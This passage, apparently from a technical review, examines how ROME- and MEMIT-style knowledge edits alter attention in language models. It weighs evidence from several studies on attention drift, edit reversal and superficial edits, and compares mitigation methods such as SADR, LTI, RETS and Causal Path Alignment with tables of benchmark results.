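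Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The same check would apply to a list of the heads that drift most after an edit. If the 20 heads that drift most in each of two resamples of the edits have 12 in common, the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. The average drift could still be very reliable.

### Significant differences that hardly matter

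*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits that differed reliably in structure but apparently did the same thing. When a sequence appeared again in a prompt, five Pythia models had to copy the word that had followed it earlier. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits. Every circuit beat 100 random sets of connections of equal size.

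Circuits from words of similar frequency overlapped more than circuits from words of different frequency. The difference was small, at 0.013 to 0.032, but its confidence interval excluded zero in all five models. Connections that appeared only in one frequency group's circuits improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own group. The advantage on their own group was statistically significant, with a Cohen's d of 0.16 to 0.51, but it nearly disappeared when the researchers changed how they disabled the rest of the network.

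They also checked whether their tests could have found a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed in six of them that the rules used different components, and found that the tests detected this. On the copying task, the tests had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so they could have missed a smaller one. A study of edited models could run a similar check by raising one head's attention to the subject by a known amount and testing whether its measure of drift identifies that head.

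Makou and colleagues also found Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation reverses when separate groups are combined, in 47 of 80 comparisons between a measure of structure and a measure of function. This could affect the drift results, because the edited facts include locations, languages, occupations and other relations. Suppose location edits average 3 nats of drift and 60 per cent error, and language edits average 1 nat and 20 per cent. The pooled correlation could be strongly positive even if, within each group, the edits with more drift had slightly less error. Calculating the correlation separately for each relation would show whether this has happened.

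### Questions that a p-value can't answer

A confounder is a third factor that influences both of the things a study compares. For drift and error, an obvious candidate is the strength of the edit. If strength correlates at 0.7 with drift and at 0.7 with error, and drift has no other connection with error, the two will still correlate at

$$0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$$

which is exactly the published figure for the distraction test. Its p-value would be just as small, and editing more facts would make it smaller still. A partial correlation removes the part that strength explains:

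$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{de} - r_{ds}\,r_{es}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ds}^2)(1 - r_{es}^2)}}$$

where $d$, $e$ and $s$ stand for drift, error and strength. With both correlations at 0.7, the result is zero. With both at 0.5, it is 0.32, so drift would keep a clear association with error. Nobody has published the two correlations with strength. The adjustment is also only as good as the measure of strength, and it can't remove a confounder that nobody has measured.

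Two explanations can also fit the data equally well, no matter how much data there is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify the right one, because A and B are interchangeable. A researcher can identify it by intervening on the components. Setting A to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the output 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both.

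No number of observations without interventions would have distinguished the three circuits in this network. The correlation in edited models has the same limitation, because it is consistent with drift causing the error, the new content causing both, or some of the drift following the error. Editing 100,000 facts instead of 1,683 would narrow the interval around 0.49 to about ±0.005, but the correlation would still be consistent with all three explanations.

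## Why edits draw attention, and whether edits depend on it

Knowing why attention drift occurs would help to choose between explanations for its correlation with error. ROME and MEMIT leave all attention parameters unchanged, so any extra attention to the subject must start with the target vector. The search for that vector rewards a high probability of the new object, whether the vector achieves this by supplying the new object itself or by making later heads attend more to the subject.

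### What the search rewards

Consider one head above the edited layer. Let $A_s$ be its attention weight on the last subject token, $v_s$ that token's value vector, $z_s$ the query–key score behind the weight, and $\bar v$ the weighted sum of values that the head collects. When $z_s$ rises slightly, the softmax raises the subject's weight in proportion to $A_s(1-A_s)$ and lowers every other weight $A_j$ in proportion to $A_sA_j$. A small change in the subject's state therefore changes what the head collects by about

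$$\Delta\bar v \approx A_s\,\Delta v_s \;+\; A_s\,(v_s-\bar v)\,\Delta z_s$$

New content ($\Delta v_s$) helps the search from the start. A higher query–key score ($\Delta z_s$) helps only once the subject's value supports New York more than the head's average does. Suppose the head gives the tower a weight of 0.3, the tower's value now supports New York by 5, and the other tokens support it by 0. The average is 1.5, so a small rise in the query–key score raises New York's score by $0.3 \times (5-1.5) = 1.05$ times that amount. Gradient descent will therefore tend to raise the query–key score too.

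The extra attention can easily extend to other questions. Suppose a head's query is $(2, 1)$ when the prompt asks for a location and $(2, -1)$ when it asks for a colour. Moving the tower's key by $(1, 0.5)$, in the direction of the location query, raises the location score by 2.5 and the colour score by 1.5, because the two queries share a large first component. The search uses the location prompt and one neutral prompt, which provide little evidence that the colour score has also risen. When the subject comes before the relation, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in", the tower's state is the same whatever question follows, and only later computation can take the question into account.

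### Blocking the gradient through attention

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 facts in GPT-2 XL. Gradient descent adjusts the target vector using the gradient of the loss, which is computed backward through the network. They blocked this gradient at the attention weights, which removes the $\Delta z_s$ term in every head. Gradient descent could still improve the content, but the gradient no longer included the vector's effect on attention.

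The results split into two groups. For about half of the facts, the new object still reached a probability above 95 per cent, as it does on average with ordinary ROME. For many of the others the probability was very low. They called the groups easy and hard to edit, and compared ordinary and blocked edits in each (scores in per cent):

| Facts | Editor | Edit success | Paraphrase | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
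| Easy | none | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | ROME, blocked | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard | none | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| | ROME, blocked | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

On the easy facts, ordinary edits lowered the distraction score by 40 points and blocked edits lowered it by about 16, while the new object stayed above 95 per cent on the edit prompt. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one part of the search and the side effect shrank. However, the blocked edits did somewhat worse on paraphrases, so they may have been a little weaker, which could explain some of the improvement.

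The results for the hard facts are more difficult to interpret. Their distraction score improved by a similar amount, but edit success fell by 27 points, and a weaker edit does less damage whatever the mechanism. With about 50 facts in the group, the 71.4 per cent figure also has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

Wang and colleagues sorted the facts by the outcome of the blocked search, counting a fact as easy if the new object's probability rose above 95 per cent. An object that probable must beat the old one, so the 100 per cent success on easy facts follows from the definition. The sorting doesn't affect the finding that about half of the facts passed the threshold. Some of the rest might have passed with more search steps. ROME normally stops after 20, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to 80 when they later added a penalty on drift.

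Blocking the gradient doesn't keep attention fixed, because the model still computes its attention weights from the altered state, and a vector chosen for its content may also happen to attract attention. The remaining loss of 16 points on easy facts could come from this attention drift, from the new content, or from both. Measuring drift in the blocked edits would help separate these causes, but the published drift figure for this experiment covers only ordinary ROME edits.

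That figure is the correlation of 0.748 between drift and difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the new object's probability after a blocked edit. Facts that were harder to insert without using attention tended to be the ones on which ordinary ROME disturbed attention most. This fits the idea that the search uses attention when content alone isn't enough. It also fits a simpler explanation, that harder facts need larger target vectors, which disturb everything more.

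### The subject shortcut

In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu and colleagues also blame the search for the target vector, but they describe the fault differently. In their account, the edited model relies on the subject and neglects the relation. They call this the subject-dominant shortcut and define it as

$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $o^*$ the new object. Once the prompt names the tower, New York is about equally likely whatever the question.

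As part of their evidence, they measured the length of the gradient of the search's loss at each token and layer above the edit, which shows how strongly a small change there would affect the loss. Over 100 edits to GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 7B, the length peaked at the last subject token and at the last relation token. In Qwen2.5 both peaks lasted until the search ended. They conclude that a route through the relation was available throughout and that the search didn't use it. This is weak evidence if the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, as "in" is in "Eiffel Tower is located in". Everything that affects the answer has to pass through that token, so its gradient would be large even in a model that didn't use the relation.

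They also used causal tracing, scrambling part of the prompt and restoring one MLP output at a time. They compared how much each restoration helped the new object in the edited model with how much it had helped the old object in the original:

$$\text{ratio} = \log\frac{\text{effect on the new object, edited model}}{\text{effect on the old object, original model}}$$

The ratio rose far more at the last subject token than at the last relation token. In a trace of the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux", the largest effect of restoring an MLP output at the subject rose from about 0.2 before the edit to about 0.8 after it, while the effect at the relation hardly grew.

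Some of this rise is automatic, because ROME writes the new object into an MLP at that token and makes it very probable. Suppose the original model gives its answer a probability of 0.25 and a restoration recovers 0.20, while the edited model gives 0.98 and the same restoration recovers 0.80. The effect has quadrupled, but in both models it is about 80 per cent of the answer's probability before scrambling. However, a general rise in probability should have enlarged the relation's effect too, so the gap between subject and relation is still evidence that edited models depend more on the subject.

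The definition is too strong. In GPT-J, the new object's average probability is 99.4 per cent on the edit prompt but 48.4 per cent on Wang and colleagues' relation test, so it still depends heavily on the question. On Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B edited with ROME scored 70.7 per cent on questions about the subject's other attributes.

Liu and colleagues traced MLP outputs but did not measure attention weights, so their diagnosis is compatible with two explanations. The model might neglect the relation because its heads give the subject too much weight, or because the subject's value vector now supplies New York to every head that reads it. Like Wang and colleagues, they found that changing only the search reduced the side effects.

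### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues go further, arguing that ROME and MEMIT need the extra attention to make the model give the new answer, and that the old fact remains stored in the model. If so, an editing method that left attention unchanged would have trouble editing anything.

Their main experiment looks for a weakness common to all edits. They made 3,000 ROME edits to CounterFact facts, one at a time, and kept the edited weight matrix from each. They then trained a single mask, a grid of zeros and ones that fits over any of these matrices:

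$$W_{\text{pruned}} = \hat W \odot K$$

Here $\hat W$ is an edited matrix, $K$ is the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so a zero in the mask deletes the weight in that position. The training rewarded masks that made the old object clearly more probable than the new one, deleted no more than a tenth of the weights, and kept the model's predictions close to the original's. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts together and masked one of the edited layers. They then tried each mask on edits it had not seen, and counted an edit as reversed if the old object was again more probable than the new one:

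| Editor | Model | Weights deleted in the layer | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% |

Without the mask, the old object ranked above the new one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases, and in 0.2 per cent for ROME on GPT-2 XL. With the mask, GPT-2 XL's top prediction after a ROME edit matched the original model's in 77 per cent of cases, so the mask usually restored the original answer as well as the ranking of the two objects. It also reversed edits to ten relations that were absent from its training, 77 per cent of them in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama-3.2, which it couldn't have done by memorising particular facts or relations. This is good evidence that different edits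 have something in common and that the old fact is usually recoverable.

### Does the mask act on attention?

Holmov and colleagues link a common weakness to attention by calculating how much each MLP and attention layer adds to the new object's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited MLP's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention layers above it then contributed much more than usual. In Llama-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed only modestly, but attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these jumps in both models.

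They call the jumps overattention, but they measured attention contributions, which can grow without any change in attention weights.

In GPT-2 XL the mask also removed the jump in the edited MLP, which is the source of the new content. Once that MLP no longer supplies "Krypton" as the element Marie Curie discovered, attention has nothing unusual to carry, so its contribution falls whether or not any head had been giving the subject too much weight. Holmov and colleagues reason the same way about Llama-3.2, where a jump in the MLPs at layers 20 to 22 disappeared together with the attention jump just before it. They conclude that the MLP activity was a consequence of attention. By the same reasoning, the attention activity in GPT-2 XL could be a consequence of the edited MLP.

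In another experiment, they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and edit success fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits need the mechanism the mask disables, but the way ROME works suggests a narrower conclusion. While searching for a target vector, ROME overrides the MLP's output at the last subject token, so masking that MLP's weights can hardly affect which vector it finds. The mask matters when ROME writes the vector into the matrix. ROME's formula assumes that every weight is available, and if the mask then deletes a tenth of them, the layer no longer returns the target.

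An update that allowed for the mask could still match the target exactly, because each of the layer's 1,600 outputs has to satisfy only one equation, and even the most heavily masked output in GPT-2 XL keeps about a quarter of its 6,400 weights. The drop to 38 per cent shows that ROME's usual update fails without the masked positions. Testing whether editing itself depends on those positions would require an update designed around the mask, and testing whether it depends on attention would require a different experiment.

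Holmov and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a random mask of the same size, but they do compare their mask with several simpler rules for choosing weights. Deleting the 30 per cent of weights most changed by the edit reversed over 90 per cent of edits. Deleting whole columns of the matrix, chosen by size or activity, reversed edits roughly in proportion to the share deleted, and reached the same level only when 90 to 100 per cent of the layer was gone. Deleting a random tenth of the weights would therefore probably reverse few edits, so the missing control doesn't seem to invalidate the claim of a common weakness.

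I would worry more about what the mask deletes, if the aim is to learn how edits work.

Zeroing a weight removes both the original weight and the edit's change to it. ROME had made large changes to only 18 per cent of the deleted weights, and by Holmov and colleagues' figures, the average change at the masked positions was about a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. When they instead pruned the largest weights of the edited matrix, setting them to zero worked far better than restoring their original values. The trained mask may therefore act partly as a second edit that opposes the first. Restoring the original values at the masked positions would show how much of the reversal comes from undoing ROME's change.

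### Reversing edits without reference to attention

Other researchers have reversed edits with no assumption about attention. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* starts from singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

$$\hat W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

A ROME update is a rank-one matrix, and it has to be large to make the model output the new object. It should therefore be among the largest terms, so dropping the first few should remove it. On this view, one procedure can undo many edits because edits are unusually large. This can't fully explain the mask's effect, because the mask mostly leaves the largest changes intact, but it shows that edits can share a weakness unrelated to attention.

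Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse some edits in a model and keep the rest. They trained gates, numbers between 0 and 1, that shrink individual entries of the largest singular vectors. In one test with ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, when the largest terms were dropped altogether, the model matched the edited model on only 21 per cent of the edits meant to stay. With the gates, it matched on 74 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits are separable if there aren't too many. Each edit thus has a part of its own as well as whatever it shares with others, and we can't tell from the success of a shared mask which part produces the new answer.

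### Where a successful edit gets its support

*The Anatomy of an Edit* compares about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods, on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. The methods are ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. For each layer's attention or MLP output $c$, the paper measures how much adding it to the residual stream $h$ changes the log-probability of an answer $y$:

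$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

It then subtracts the same quantity in the unedited model. When an edit succeeds, MLPs add almost nothing to the new answer's support in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama-2, so most of that support comes from attention in the middle and late layers.

This agrees with Holmov and colleagues about where the new answer gets its support, but it weakens their interpretation. In-context editing produces a broadly similar pattern, and it puts the new fact in the prompt, so attention has to retrieve it from there. Strong attention contributions may simply occur whenever a model retrieves an answer from earlier in a prompt. In the comparison with failed edits, only the location of the support for the new answer is informative, because a successful edit has more total support by definition.

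The two papers seem to disagree about what happens to the old answer. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports that attention and MLPs together suppress it in the middle layers, whereas Holmov and colleagues found that MLPs above the edit behave much as before. The choice of measure may explain this. Suppose Paris has a score of 3 and New York 0, with no other candidates. If a layer only adds 5 to New York's score, the probability of Paris falls from 95 to 12 per cent, and its log-probability drops by about 2.1. This looks like suppression, although Paris's score hasn't changed.

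The same paper tests this more directly by shifting activations at the last token towards those produced by prompts that express the new fact, without changing any weights. On 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, shifting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for MLP outputs in the same layers. In Llama-2, with layers 13 to 31, the figures were 94 per cent for attention and 0 per cent for MLP outputs. New information in those attention outputs is therefore enough to change the answer. But the intervention replaces whole outputs, so it doesn't show that a head must attend to the subject more than usual.

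### When the old answer comes back

If edits leave the old fact in place, some prompts should bring it out. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. In the paper's example, an edit changes Llama-3's answer for the President of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

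Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening: a Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object repeated, and a question like the one above. After the Wikipedia summary, Llama-3 returned to the old answer in 55 per cent of cases with ROME, 53 per cent with MEMIT and 73 per cent with AlphaEdit. After the question, the rates were 38, 37 and 35 per cent. The test set contained only cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so the rates can be used to compare editors but don't measure how common the problem is.

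To find the cause, they ran the same edited model with and without the opening and swapped hidden states between the runs. At the last subject token, the swap mattered in early layers, where the opening made the new object less prominent but still left it ranked above the old one. At the last token of the prompt, the swap mattered in later layers, where the opening made the old object more probable than the new one. The old object therefore doesn't seem to come from the subject's early state.

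Xie and colleagues then looked for heads whose output, projected onto the vocabulary, gave the old answer a probability above 10 per cent, and set those outputs to zero. In Llama-3 edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. The heads contribute to the return of the old answer, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one without them.

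The rise in the new answer's probability is not separate evidence, because probabilities sum to 1 and a fall in the old answer's probability must raise the total for the others. If every other answer had gained in proportion, the new answer would have reached about 24.8 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B edited with MEMIT provides better evidence, because the new answer rose from 12.2 to 26.1 per cent, while proportional gains would have raised it only to 19.4 per cent.

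All three openings contain or describe the old object, so it is unclear where these heads get it. They may retrieve a fact that the edit left intact, perhaps from attention parameters, where Geva and colleagues found that some subject–answer associations are stored. Or they may copy "Biden" from the opening, much as an unedited model tends to repeat a name in the distraction test. An opening about a third politician would help distinguish these explanations. If the model answered with that politician's name just as often, copying would be the better explanation.

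### Experiments that would separate the accounts

These studies agree that the search for the target vector creates the conditions for the side effects, that attention in the middle and late layers carries the new answer to the end of the prompt, and that the old answer often remains recoverable. Some attention heads promote the new answer on ordinary prompts, while others bring back the old one after a special opening, and these two findings are compatible.

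The studies disagree about whether an edit needs the extra attention. Wang and colleagues' easy facts count against Holmov and colleagues' general claim that it does, because the new object passed 95 per cent even though the search could not target attention. Editors that penalise drift also still write nearly every fact. The hard facts fit Holmov and colleagues' claim better. Some edits may depend on extra attention while others don't, but none of these experiments tested an edit while holding attention at its original level.

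That test is simple to describe. A researcher would run the edited model on the edit prompt and its paraphrases, with the original model's attention weights in every layer above the edit and the edited model's own values. Wang and colleagues made this swap in ten layers at a time, for the relation and distraction tests. On the edit prompt, the possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | New object on the edit prompt | New object on the relation test |
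|---|---|---|
| Extra attention is a side effect | stays probable | becomes improbable |
| Extra attention is how the edit works | becomes improbable | becomes improbable |
| New content is enough for both | stays probable | stays probable |

Wang and colleagues found that the swap cut the new object's probability by 89.6 per cent on the relation test, which is already evidence against the last row for GPT-J. Testing on the edit prompt would distinguish between the other two rows. Reporting easy and hard facts separately would show whether the answer depends on difficulty. Ideally, difficulty would be measured on a different set of prompts.

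A similar swap, running the masked model with the edited model's attention weights, would show how the mask works. It would restore any extra attention but not the deleted content. If the new answer came back, the mask would work through attention, as Holmov and colleagues believe. If the old answer stayed, the mask would work mainly by removing the content ROME wrote.

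## Editing with less disturbance to attention

Most methods for reducing an edit's side effects change the search for the target vector, because the extra attention to the subject starts there. Others move the edit to a different token, restrict the weight update, edit attention parameters as well, or leave the weights unchanged.

### Penalising heads that attend too much

Wang and colleagues add a penalty on attention drift to the search and call the method Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR). At each step, the search tries a vector $z$ at the last subject token and runs the rest of the network on the edit prompt, with varied beginnings. For each layer, SADR finds the largest weight that any head in the original model gave to the last subject token on that prompt. This is the layer's ceiling. It then selects every head whose weight on the subject now exceeds the ceiling, and penalises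 how far that head's whole row of attention weights has moved:

$$R(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{j}\;\sum_{(l,h)\,\in\,\mathcal{H}_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(A_j^{l,h}\,\|\,A_j'^{\,l,h}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{H}_j = \left\{(l,h) : A_{j,s}'^{\,l,h} > c_j^{\,l}\right\}$$

Here $j$ indexes the varied beginnings, $c_j^{\,l}$ is the ceiling for layer $l$, and $\mathcal{H}_j$ is the set of selected heads. $A_j^{l,h}$ is the last token's row of attention weights in the original model for head $h$ of layer $l$, and $A_j'^{\,l,h}$ is the same row with $z$ in place. The subscript $s$ denotes the weight on the last subject token. The search minimises ROME's usual loss plus $\gamma R(z)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

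Suppose three heads in a layer originally give "Tower" weights of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, so the ceiling is 0.40. If a trial vector changes these to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.38, only the second head incurs a penalty. The first head's weight has more than tripled, but it is still below the ceiling.

In tests of ROME on GPT-J at several values of $\gamma$, penalising only selected heads gave better edit success and specificity than penalising all heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that only excessive attention needs correcting. Penalising every head probably works less well because the KL divergence is positive for any change, so the penalty also discourages shifts that are harmless or necessary for the edit.

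With ROME on GPT-J, SADR raised the time per edit from 7.8 to 9.7 seconds.

### Results with SADR

These are the relation and distraction scores for ROME with and without the penalty, in per cent:

| Model | Relation: unedited | ROME | with SADR | Distraction: unedited | ROME | with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
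| GPT-NeoX 20B | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.9 | 34.9 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 85.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Both scores rise in every model, but the penalty reduces distraction failures much more than relation failures. On GPT-J, it recovers 60 per cent of the loss on the distraction test and 23 per cent of the loss on the relation test. Across the five models, it recovers 39 to 60 per cent of the distraction loss and 16 to 36 per cent of the relation loss. After a SADR edit, GPT-J still fails 72 per cent of relation items, compared with 20 per cent before editing.

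On the edit prompt, the average probability of the new object in GPT-J stays above 99 per cent. On paraphrases, it falls from 76.9 to 53.7 per cent. The paraphrase score falls only from 99.6 to 96.4 per cent, because it compares two answers and so doesn't reflect most of the drop in probability.

SADR's gains with other editors vary. On Llama-3, it raised MEMIT's relation score from 17.4 to 35.4 per cent and its distraction score from 30.6 to 45.6. On GPT-NeoX, it raised MEMIT's distraction score only from 16.2 to 18.5. Wang and colleagues also added the penalty to the training of MEND and of WISE, a memory-based editor. MEND's relation score rose by 15 points and WISE's by 11, but both distraction scores stayed below 13 per cent.

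Nine annotators also compared texts from models edited with and without SADR. In the comparison with plain ROME, they preferred the SADR text for specificity in 28.3 per cent of ratings and the ROME text in 17.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. For fluency, the figures were 51.7 and 32.8 per cent. In the comparison with PMET, the SADR texts did slightly worse on edit success.

These ratings are weak evidence. For each editor, the 360 ratings cover only 40 pairs of texts, and the annotators largely agreed with one another, so the ratings carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. With so little information, a lead of 28 to 17 per cent could easily be due to chance. The prompts also named the edited subject and relation, so the annotators weren't judging answers to unrelated questions.

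### Is a penalised edit just a weaker edit?

A penalty on attention also restricts the target vector, ruling out vectors that would have made New York more probable. The fall in paraphrase probability suggests that the resulting edits are weaker, and weaker edits do less damage whatever the mechanism. For example, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J with a limit on how much each weight could change. The edited model scored 77.1 per cent on EVOKE's relation test, close to the unedited model's 80.4, but only 45.4 per cent on paraphrases.

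SADR should therefore be compared with a ROME edit of the same strength. Wang and colleagues did this on 500 facts in GPT-J, weakening or strengthening ordinary ROME by changing the number of search steps (7 to 120), the learning rate, or the weight of the term that guards against essence drift. They measured edit success by the new object's probability, which is more sensitive than the pass rate. At a given level of edit success, SADR kept more specificity than any of the three adjustments. Weaker editing alone therefore doesn't explain SADR's advantage, at least when researchers change one setting at a time. It would also be useful to compare SADR with a direct limit on the length of the target vector.

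Making the penalty stronger barely helps. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.08 increased the relation score on 500 facts from 33.8 to 34.1 per cent and the distraction score from 49.1 to 50.8. Such a small change is expected from a ceiling, since the penalty disappears once every head is below it. The penalty did better on this sample than on the full set.

Restoring the original attention weights, by contrast, removed most of the wrong answer's probability on the relation test. That swap used the relation prompt, whereas SADR uses only the edit prompt. The remaining failures could come from heads that drift below the ceiling, from drift that appears only with other questions, or from new content. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. Measuring the signed change in attention on relation prompts after SADR edits would help distinguish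 these causes.

### Imitating a model that has the fact in its prompt

*Learn the Inference* (LTI), a method by Zhang and colleagues, improves the search without using attention weights. An unedited model can usually use a new fact stated in its prompt, so LTI makes the edited model imitate that behaviour.

The researcher first gives the original model the new fact followed by the edit prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. Eiffel Tower is located in". The search then looks for a target vector that does three things when the added sentence is absent. It should give the subject's last token a similar state at a chosen layer above the edit, give similar probabilities for the next word, and make the new object likely. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

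$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$$

The first two terms are KL divergences from the original model's run, and the third is ROME's usual reward for the new object.

On GPT-J with ROME, LTI raised the relation score on EVOKE from 6.8 to 28.4 per cent and the distraction score from 32.6 to 49.7, while the paraphrase score fell from 99.3 to 96.3. These changes are close to SADR's, although the relation questions differ. A penalty on attention therefore appears not to be the only way to avoid this damage. LTI may also reduce drift, and measuring drift would test this.

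LTI also raised the score on multi-hop questions from 34.9 to 69.8 per cent, by suppressing the wrong answer rather than by improving reasoning. The average probability of the new object, which is the wrong answer to these questions, fell from 41.0 to 11.1 per cent, while that of the right answer hardly changed, from 18.0 to 17.2 per cent.

The output term accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the results were about as poor as ROME's, whereas some of the improvement remained without the subject term. One explanation is that the output term gives the search a realistic level of confidence to match, while ROME keeps raising the new object's probability towards 1.

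Zhang and colleagues tried simpler remedies on MEMIT as well. Adding paraphrases of the new fact to the search made every side-effect score worse. Adding other facts about the same subject improved them all, which makes sense because ROME and MEMIT otherwise use almost no information about the subject's other relations. On ROME, LTI still did better than adding these facts.

Training a model to be certain of a new fact causes a related problem when the new object has several tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, found that editing methods overfit some of these tokens sooner than others. After "New", for example, a model already gives "York" a high probability, so further training on "York" mostly overfits it. Their method, OVERTONE, gives each token its own softened target, depending on how far the model has already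 overfitted that token. They report improvements with four editing methods on two language models, with almost no extra computation. OVERTONE addresses the model's confidence in the new answer, so any effect on attention would be indirect.

### Moving the edit to the relation

ROME edits at the last subject token, which often comes before the relation in the prompt. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RETS, which edits at the last relation token instead, such as "in" in "Eiffel Tower is located in". The state at that token can hold information about both the tower and the request for a location. RETS also edits a later layer than ROME does, layer 18 in GPT-J. When the relation ends the prompt, attention doesn't have to carry the new object from the subject to the final token.

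Now the difficulty is to keep the edit away from other subjects. The lookup keys at "in" are fairly similar for any subject with the same relation, with an average cosine of 0.54 on neighbour prompts. Paraphrases of the edited fact have less similar keys, at 0.39. A simple edit there therefore spreads to the Louvre and misses "Eiffel Tower stands in". To protect other subjects, RETS adds keys $K_r$ from 20,000 prompts about them to the statistic in ROME's update, replacing $C^{-1}$ with

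$$\left(C + K_rK_r^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

This constraint raised the neighbour score on GPT-J from 23.7 to 65.5 per cent, still below ROME's 79.4. RETS raised the relation score from ROME's 48.5 to 83.3 per cent, so it reduced one kind of spillover but increased another. The paraphrase score fell from 99.0 to 74.2. The generated text also became more repetitive. Fluency, which measures the variety of word pairs and triples, fell from 620.5 to 542.4, mostly because of the constraint.

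### Causal Path Alignment

The same team's later method, Causal Path Alignment (CPA), still edits at the subject but makes the edit's effect pass through the relation. Liu and colleagues split the search for the target vector into two phases. In GPT-J, they edit layer 6 and use the state at the last relation token in layer 11 as an intermediate goal.

In the first phase, the subject keeps its original state. The search changes only the layer 11 state $h_r$ until the model predicts the new object, with a KL term to limit other changes in its predictions. The result is the anchor, $h_r^*$. In the second phase, the anchor stays fixed, and the search looks for a vector $v_s$ at the last subject token that makes the network produce the anchor by itself:

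$$\mathcal{L}_2(v_s) = \left\|F(v_s, p) - h_r^*\right\|$$

$F(v_s, p)$ is the network's state at the last relation token in layer 11 when it processes prompt $p$ with $v_s$ in place. ROME's ordinary update then writes $v_s$ into the MLP.

This arrangement removes much of the benefit of attracting attention in later layers. The second phase depends only on layers up to 11, whereas Wang and colleagues linked errors on the relation test to drift in layers 14 to 23. In the first phase, the subject still carries the old content, so more attention to it would do little to promote New York. Liu and colleagues don't report attention weights, so this is only a prediction.

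They derive the two phases by factorising a probability:

$$P(o^*, h_r \mid v_s) = P(o^* \mid h_r, v_s)\;P(h_r \mid v_s)$$

They then replace the first factor with $P(o^* \mid h_r)$, which assumes that the subject affects the answer only through $h_r$. The finished edit doesn't guarantee this, because heads above layer 11 can still read the subject's altered state directly. However, when Liu and colleagues repeated their causal tracing after CPA edits, the relation token's influence had moved closer to the subject's, so the edit relies less on the subject than before.

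The next table gives their results as percentages. The first three columns come from CounterFact_RS, a version of CounterFact with relation questions added. The last two come from EVOKE, where ROME's scores closely match those Zhang and colleagues published for the relation test.

| Editor | GPT-J, relation | GPT-J, neighbour | Qwen2.5 7B, relation | GPT-J, EVOKE | Qwen2.5 7B, EVOKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
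| ROME | 52.8 | 79.3 | 70.7 | 6.1 | 42.6 |
| MEMIT | 66.8 | 81.1 | 64.7 | 12.3 | 52.6 |
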